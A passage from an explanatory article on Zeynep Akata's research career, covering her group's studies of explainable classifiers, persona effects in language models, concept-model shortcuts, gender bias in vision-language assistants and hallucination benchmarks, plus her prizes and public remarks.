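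The method beat earlier zero-shot methods by a wide margin on a new insect collection with DNA from over a thousand species. *BarcodeBERT* (2023) later replaced the network that encodes the DNA with a larger model trained on insect barcodes. Accuracy on unseen species rose by only 1.9 points, so better DNA encoding alone may not improve accuracy much more. *CLIBD* (2024) described the method as one of the few to use both pictures and DNA. Akata's collaborators developed the method further in a 2023 paper in an ecology journal on identifying insects at large scale.

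### Twenty questions with a neural network

*Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2021) addresses the third question, communication between agents. It splits a classifier into two models that exchange yes-or-no messages. Stephan Alaniz was Akata's doctoral student. The numbers below come from an earlier version, *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (Alaniz and Akata, 2019).

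Two models classify a picture, but only one, the observer, has access to it. The other, the classifier, picks an attribute, such as "has whiskers", and the observer returns yes or no. The classifier updates its memory and its guess, then picks the next attribute, until its confidence is high enough or it reaches a limit. Since every answer is yes or no, all the possible sequences form a decision tree that a person can draw and read.

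Training minimises a loss averaged over the T steps:

Loss = (1/T) Σₜ [class error at step t + λ × attribute error at step t]

The class error is high when the current guess gives the correct class a low probability, which favours short sequences. The attribute error is high when the observer's answer differs from the human label for that class. It applies only to attributes that the classifier queries, so the two models can skip attributes that are hard to detect. With λ = 0, the models learn their own questions, which have no names.

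| Percentage of pictures classified correctly | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 96.0 | 80.1 |
| Two models, unnamed questions | 95.3 | 70.6 |
| Two models, named questions | 89.8 | 44.7 |
| Classical decision tree, named attributes | 73.9 | 4.9 |

Readable questions lower accuracy by about six points on animals and by 35 on birds. Non-experts most need an explanation when species look alike, as birds often do.

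This design goes further towards answering the faithfulness objection than the sentence generators did, because the classifier receives only the answers and so bases its decision on them. When the system mistook a white tiger for a lion, the sequence showed that it went wrong at the answer "no stripes". The explanation is therefore introspective, but like a justification, it also uses words that a user understands.

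The difficulty now lies in the observer, which is still an opaque network. The first question in the animal tree is whether the animal eats meat, which a photograph seldom shows, so the observer must be inferring the answer from something else. Its answers matched the human labels 96 percent of the time on animals but only 73 percent on birds, so a "yes" to a named feature of a bird may mean something different. Alaniz and Akata suggest that users could spot misclassified pictures by looking for wrong answers. On animals, the share of matching answers fell from 97 percent for correctly classified pictures to 84 percent for misclassified ones, which would help. On birds it fell only from 75 to 72 percent, too little to help much.

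### Language models in other people's roles

By 2023 large language models could describe a bird without annotators, and the group began to study the models themselves. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) put the words "If you were a" and a role, such as a four-year-old or an ornithologist, into the instructions and measured what changed. They tested Vicuna-13B, which anyone could download, and for the descriptions also OpenAI's ChatGPT, both now long outdated. DEXIM funded part of the work.

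The first task was a ten-turn game with two slot machines of unknown value. A player has to balance trying both machines (exploring) against staying with the better one (exploiting). Vicuna earned more as its assigned age rose from 2 to 20, with no significant change from 20 to 60. It also explored less and exploited more as the age rose, and these effects were statistically clear but small. Salewski and colleagues compare this with child development, where younger children explore more. But a model trained on text about children may simply be reproducing what people write about them.

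Vicuna answered multiple-choice exam questions best when given the role of an expert on the subject, next best as an expert in a related subject, and worse as an expert in an unrelated field. This pattern did not hold on subjects where the model scored close to chance, such as high-school macroeconomics.

The last task returned to zero-shot recognition. The language model described each of 200 bird species and 196 car models in about 45 words, and the team removed the names. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, then had to match photographs to the descriptions. Akata's work in Grenoble had used attributes for the same purpose, on the same bird collection. CLIP got about 4 percent of the cars right when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9 percent when it played a twenty-year-old. ChatGPT's descriptions were about twice as useful when it played an expert on the subject, birds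 or cars, as when it played an expert on the other.

The race and gender of the persona also changed the results, though neither is relevant to describing a bird or a car. ChatGPT described both birds and cars better as a white person, while Vicuna described cars better as a black person. Vicuna described birds better as a woman, and ChatGPT described cars better as a man. The study tests only the models' outward behaviour, so it can reveal a bias that nobody asked about, but it doesn't explain how the bias arises inside the model.

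### Prizes from 2019 to 2023

Akata received three early-career honours in these years. The Werner-von-Siemens-Ring foundation, which promotes the technical sciences, honoured her as a young scientist in 2019. She won the German Pattern Recognition Award in 2021 and the European Computer Vision Association's Young Researcher Award in 2022.

The Alfried Krupp Prize, announced on 29 June 2023, was worth far more, giving her €1 million to spend on research over five years. It goes to scientists and engineers in their first professorship at a German university, and the selection committee chose her from 36 nominees. Ursula Gather, who chairs the board of the Alfried Krupp Foundation, cited Akata's work on learning without labelled data, her use of several kinds of data, and her efforts to strengthen trust in the technology. The first two have solid results behind them. The third is more of an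 aim, since neither the e-ViL study nor the decision-tree study measured whether explanations lead people to trust a system when they should. Akata spent only the first few months of those five years in Tübingen.

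## What has Akata done in Munich, and what does she say about AI?

On 1 January 2024, Akata became founding director of the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich and a Liesel Beckmann Distinguished Professor of Computer Science at TUM.

### The professorship and the institute

TUM awards the Liesel Beckmann title to honour women in senior academic positions and encourage younger women to go into science, according to the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *Giulia Zanderighi receives Liesel Beckmann Professorship*. The title is named after the university's first woman professor, according to TUM's *Diversity research*. Holders also become honorary fellows of TUM's Institute for Advanced Study. Akata was not the first to combine the title with a post at Helmholtz Munich. TUM-IAS's *TUM Liesel Beckmann Distinguished Professors* also lists Julia Schnabel of Helmholtz Munich,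 who works on machine learning for medical imaging and received the title in 2021.

Her institute belongs to Helmholtz Munich's Computational Health Center and to Helmholtz AI, which promotes AI across the Helmholtz Association's research centres. Helmholtz Munich probably wanted the institute because a doctor who gets a diagnosis from a program needs to know what in the scan led to it, though Helmholtz Munich's *Institute of Explainable Machine Learning* describes the purpose more generally, as understanding AI models so that people can build more reliable and transparent systems.

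Akata explained the move in a Helmholtz Munich interview, *Extending the limits of our curiosity with the help of technological tools*, last updated in March 2024. She said she was most excited about building an institute from scratch, where she could add independent research groups to her own team of doctoral students and postdocs. The centre's medical knowledge, data and people also attracted her, and she wanted to create a hub for machine learning researchers who apply their findings to health and the environment.

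In late 2026 the institute was still about the size of a single research group. The team list in Explainable Machine Learning Munich's *We move forward* has three postdocs, twelve doctoral researchers, a research scientist, students, visitors and outside collaborators, but no independent groups. The collaborators include Cordelia Schmid, who directed Akata's thesis, and Stephan Alaniz, Akata's former doctoral student.

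Akata has also helped run the field's main conferences. Her Helmholtz Munich group page lists her as a program chair of CVPR 2024 and ECCV 2026. Program chairs organise the reviewing and make the final decisions on which papers to accept. She did the same job for the German pattern recognition conference in 2020.

In three of its recent studies, the group looked for faults in existing models. Her European project DEXIM and the Alfried Krupp Foundation helped fund all three. None of the studies uses medical images.

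### Do concept models look at the concepts?

A concept bottleneck model classifies a picture by first deciding which named attributes the picture shows, such as a blue crown, and then picking the species from those attributes. Like the group's earlier yes-or-no classifier, this seems to answer the faithfulness objection. But the model could take a shortcut by recognising a blue jay as a whole and then reporting every attribute that blue jays usually have. The explanation would then be circular, because the model would have inferred the blue crown from the species that the crown was supposed to help identify.

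Ordinary tests can't detect the shortcut, because they show familiar species with their usual attributes. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) therefore made pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. When they simply prompted an image generator for this bird, it produced an ordinary blue jay, so they guided it with a second picture.

1. The generator starts both pictures from the same random noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other asks for any bird with a yellow crown.
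2. At each step the generator predicts the noise to remove from each picture. Where the two predictions are close, both pictures use the average. Elsewhere each keeps its own.
3. The share of averaged values shrinks as the pictures develop, so they begin closely tied and finish independently.
4. The team discards the second picture.

The team tried 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, with 500 pictures of each. They used a separate model to check whether the new attribute was visible, and for each combination they kept the 50 pictures with the highest model confidence. After people checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, 768 remained, with 38,400 pictures in total.

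The table gives percentages for five of the models. The column for the old attribute is 100 minus the published score for correctly leaving that attribute out. "Species" labels give every picture of a species the same attributes, while "picture" labels describe each photograph separately.

| Model | Training labels | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Attribute accuracy on ordinary photographs |
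|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, steps trained separately | species | 40.8 | 48.4 | 95.9 |
| Concept bottleneck, steps trained together | species | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.1 |
| Concept bottleneck, steps trained separately | picture | 32.8 | 26.4 | 81.6 |
| Concept bottleneck, steps trained together | picture | 27.1 | 32.9 | 83.4 |
| Concept embedding | species | 45.7 | 12.8 | 77.9 |

People identified the new attribute 94.0 percent of the time and chose the old one only 3.2 percent. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every concept model predicted the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That comparison is a bit harsh, because most birds lack most attributes and a model may have learned to predict by default that an attribute is absent. One variant predicted the new attribute in only 0.39 percent of cases and never predicted the old one.

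Comparing the two middle columns is more informative. Three of the four bottleneck models predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one, which is strong evidence for the shortcut. The concept embedding model, which represents each attribute by a vector instead of a single number, detected the change in many cases, but fewer than half.

CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute from a group or answer "none". They picked the new attribute 39 to 47 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for guessing. They still picked the old attribute two to three times as often as guessing would.

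The artificial look of the pictures might explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them, since a species classifier had recognised every unaltered generated picture of the 33 species in the test.

A later study by other researchers, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), found related evidence in real photographs. It used concept models that show where in a picture they detect each attribute. With species labels, the models located head attributes near the right spot 80 percent of the time, but body attributes only 18 percent of the time. The head is the best clue to the species, so the models had come to rely on it for other attributes too. With picture labels, the results were more balanced, at 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body, but the models still almost never located leg and tail attributes correctly.

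### Gender bias in vision-language assistants

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues (2024) tested 22 openly available models that answer questions about pictures. The team included Alaniz and Trevor Darrell, Akata's former host at Berkeley, and presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

They used 5,000 pictures of adults, balanced between men and women, and left out pictures that revealed the person's job. For each picture, they asked the models whether the person had a certain personality trait or skill, or would suit a certain occupation, covering 20 traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Only "unsure" was justified, because a photograph can't settle any of these questions, but the models seldom gave that answer.

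The team compared the average probability of "yes" for men and women, and counted a model as biased on an attribute if the difference was statistically significant at the 0.001 level. Every model was biased on more than 65 percent of the traits, and two reached 95 percent. Models associated "moody" and "arrogant" more with men, but also "humble". Among the skills, they associated "lead" and "work under pressure" more with men, and "multitask" and "communicate effectively" more with women.

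For occupations, the models largely reproduced the gender imbalances of the American labour market. They associated carpentry and construction work with men, and nursing and reception work with women. The newer and more capable models tended to be biased on the most occupations. Three models in the InternVL2 series were biased on more than 80 percent of occupations, while most models in the older LLaVA-1.5 series were below 40 percent.

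These percentages show how widespread the bias is, but not how large it is. With 500 men and 500 women, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough to pass the test. The pictures of men and women may also differ in ways the team did not control for. If the women smile more often, for example, a model could call the men moody because of their expressions.

The team then tried to remove the bias from five of the models. Most of their methods minimised this loss:

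Loss = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

The loss is zero when the model is evenly split between "yes" and "no". To prune the model, the researchers estimated how much each weight w contributes to a loss L as |∂L/∂w × w|, once for this same bias loss and once for errors on a general test. They then removed the parts of the network that mattered most for bias and least for general performance.

The table shows the percentage of attributes with significant bias, averaged over the five models, and the change in score on MMBench, a general test of understanding pictures. The team measured bias on attributes they had not used in training.

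| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | Change in MMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | – |
| Written instruction not to judge by appearance | 80 | 40 | 41 | −11% |
| Pruning 10 percent of the language model | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35% |
| Retraining small add-on matrices (LoRA) | 56 | 22 | 38 | −10% |
| Retraining the whole language model | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24% |
| Learning a prefix for the prompt | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59% |

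Girrbach and colleagues recommend retraining, with LoRA as the cautious option. The learned prefix removed the most bias, but it damaged the models so badly that it hardly counts as a success. Retraining did not always help, and it made the least biased of the five models more biased.

A more basic problem is that the loss trains a model to split its probability between two unjustified answers when it should answer "unsure". The team chose this target because the models gave "unsure" so little probability to begin with. Retraining did make "unsure" more likely in their examples, but only as a side effect.

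### False details in long questions

Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes hallucinate, describing things that aren't there. Earlier tests mostly used questions about one object at a time. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a question combines a false detail with true ones. For a photograph of a brown dog with a red collar on a sofa, a model may correctly answer no when asked if there is a cat, but wrongly answer yes when asked if there is a brown dog with a blue collar on a sofa.

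The team first asked yes-or-no questions at seven levels of detail. Each question contained one false element, so the correct answer was always "no". InternVL3.5-14B, an open model from 2025, was right about 80 percent of the time at the simplest level and about 20 percent at the three most detailed levels. On a second set of pictures, its accuracy fell from about 58 to 15 percent.

A model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score on those questions. The main benchmark therefore pairs every false question with a true one and gives five possible answers to each. To answer the false question correctly, the model must also identify what the picture shows. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so guessing succeeds 1/5 × 1/5 = 4 percent of the time. The roughly 88,000 questions cover several objects, several attributes of one object, or several relations between objects.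 A fourth type is a "what" question with a false premise, such as what is lying beside the green rock when the rock is grey.

The team also made training data from captions of other pictures. Each question came with a good answer and a bad one, and the training method, direct preference optimization, used this loss:

Loss = −log σ(β(Δ − Δ₀))

Δ is the log-probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one, and Δ₀ is the same difference in the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, Δ equals Δ₀ and the loss is 0.69. If Δ grows by 10, the loss falls to 0.31, so training rewards the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the original model did.

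These are the percentages of pairs that four models answered correctly on the smaller of the two picture sets.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 21.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B after the training | 80.0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, a larger version | 77.8 | 78.1 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 58.2 |

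The training raised the model's score on relations by 24.2 points, putting it ahead of the larger version. The trained model remained far behind both the larger version and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on false-premise questions. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 perform.

Such training does not seem to have made the model too ready to say "no", since the average score on six general tests rose slightly, from 68.0 to 69.4. Because the training questions have the same four forms as the test, Xiao and colleagues also trained a smaller version on one form at a time to check whether the skill carried over to the others. They concluded that it did. This was mostly true, but training only on relations lowered the score on objects from 74.2 to 69.2. The benchmark also contains some errors, because language models wrote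 the false details and people checked only samples.

### Honours since 2024

The German business magazine *Capital* included Akata in its "Top 40 under 40" in 2024, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) reported in *Zeynep Akata Selected as One of the 'Top 40 Under 40'* (2024). She is a principal investigator at MCML.

On 25 September 2025, in Halle, Akata received the €50,000 ZukunftsWissen Prize from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and the Commerzbank Foundation. The prize goes each year to an early-career scientist whose field relates to the theme of the academy's annual assembly, which in 2025 was artificial intelligence. Leopoldina's *“ZukunftsWissen” Prize for computer scientist Zeynep Akata* (2025) cites her work combining images and language, starting with attribute label embedding in 2013.

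The announcement's example overstates what label embedding can do. In it, a model that has seen only cats and dogs recognises a zebra from a description, but label embedding could not learn what hooves look like from cats and dogs.

MCML's news about her, collected in *#akata*, includes no later personal honour up to September 2026. Her doctoral student Luca Eyring received a Google PhD Fellowship in 2025.

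### Public statements about AI

In 2021 Akata told Authaler that "thinking about explainability from the user's perspective is really necessary". She thought it was bold of a university to name a chair after explainable machine learning. In her view, researchers in the field have to ask why a model works or fails. Explaining a model to users can conflict with understanding it, as the faithfulness objection shows, and the *SUB* study is a good example of checking for this conflict.

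In early 2024, when ChatGPT was already in wide use, Akata sounded enthusiastic about AI. She told Helmholtz Munich that people could think of AI agents as collaborators that help them, and that she was grateful to be alive during the boom. She also said that rapid progress lets researchers adapt existing methods to medicine or the environment, but that the fear of missing out can cause constant stress. She said that she and her staff were in a "constant battle" to stay productive and motivated and to keep the workplace psychologically safe.

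Her most recent statement is in a short film that MCML released on 28 May 2026. "You can think of a foundation model like a mirror to society", she says, adding that a distorted mirror gives a distorted image. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.) The gender study partly supports the comparison. Its results on occupations match the labour market closely, but its results on skills do not follow the usual stereotypes that men are good at working independently and women at caring for others.

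In the film she also argues that explainability should guide the development of models, not just audits of finished ones. Researchers would find the components responsible for flawed decisions and adjust them. Pruning in the gender study was a similar attempt, but it did more damage than retraining with LoRA and removed less bias from skills. Pruning is only one crude method, but the result shows that finding the responsible components and changing them safely is still difficult.

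Her Helmholtz Munich profile lists accountable AI that complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a research goal. This is an aim for her systems, not an opinion on how governments should regulate AI. The remarks on EU policy in the 2021 article are Authaler's own. The two interviews and MCML's summary of the film contain no statement by Akata on AI regulation, catastrophic risk or superintelligence.
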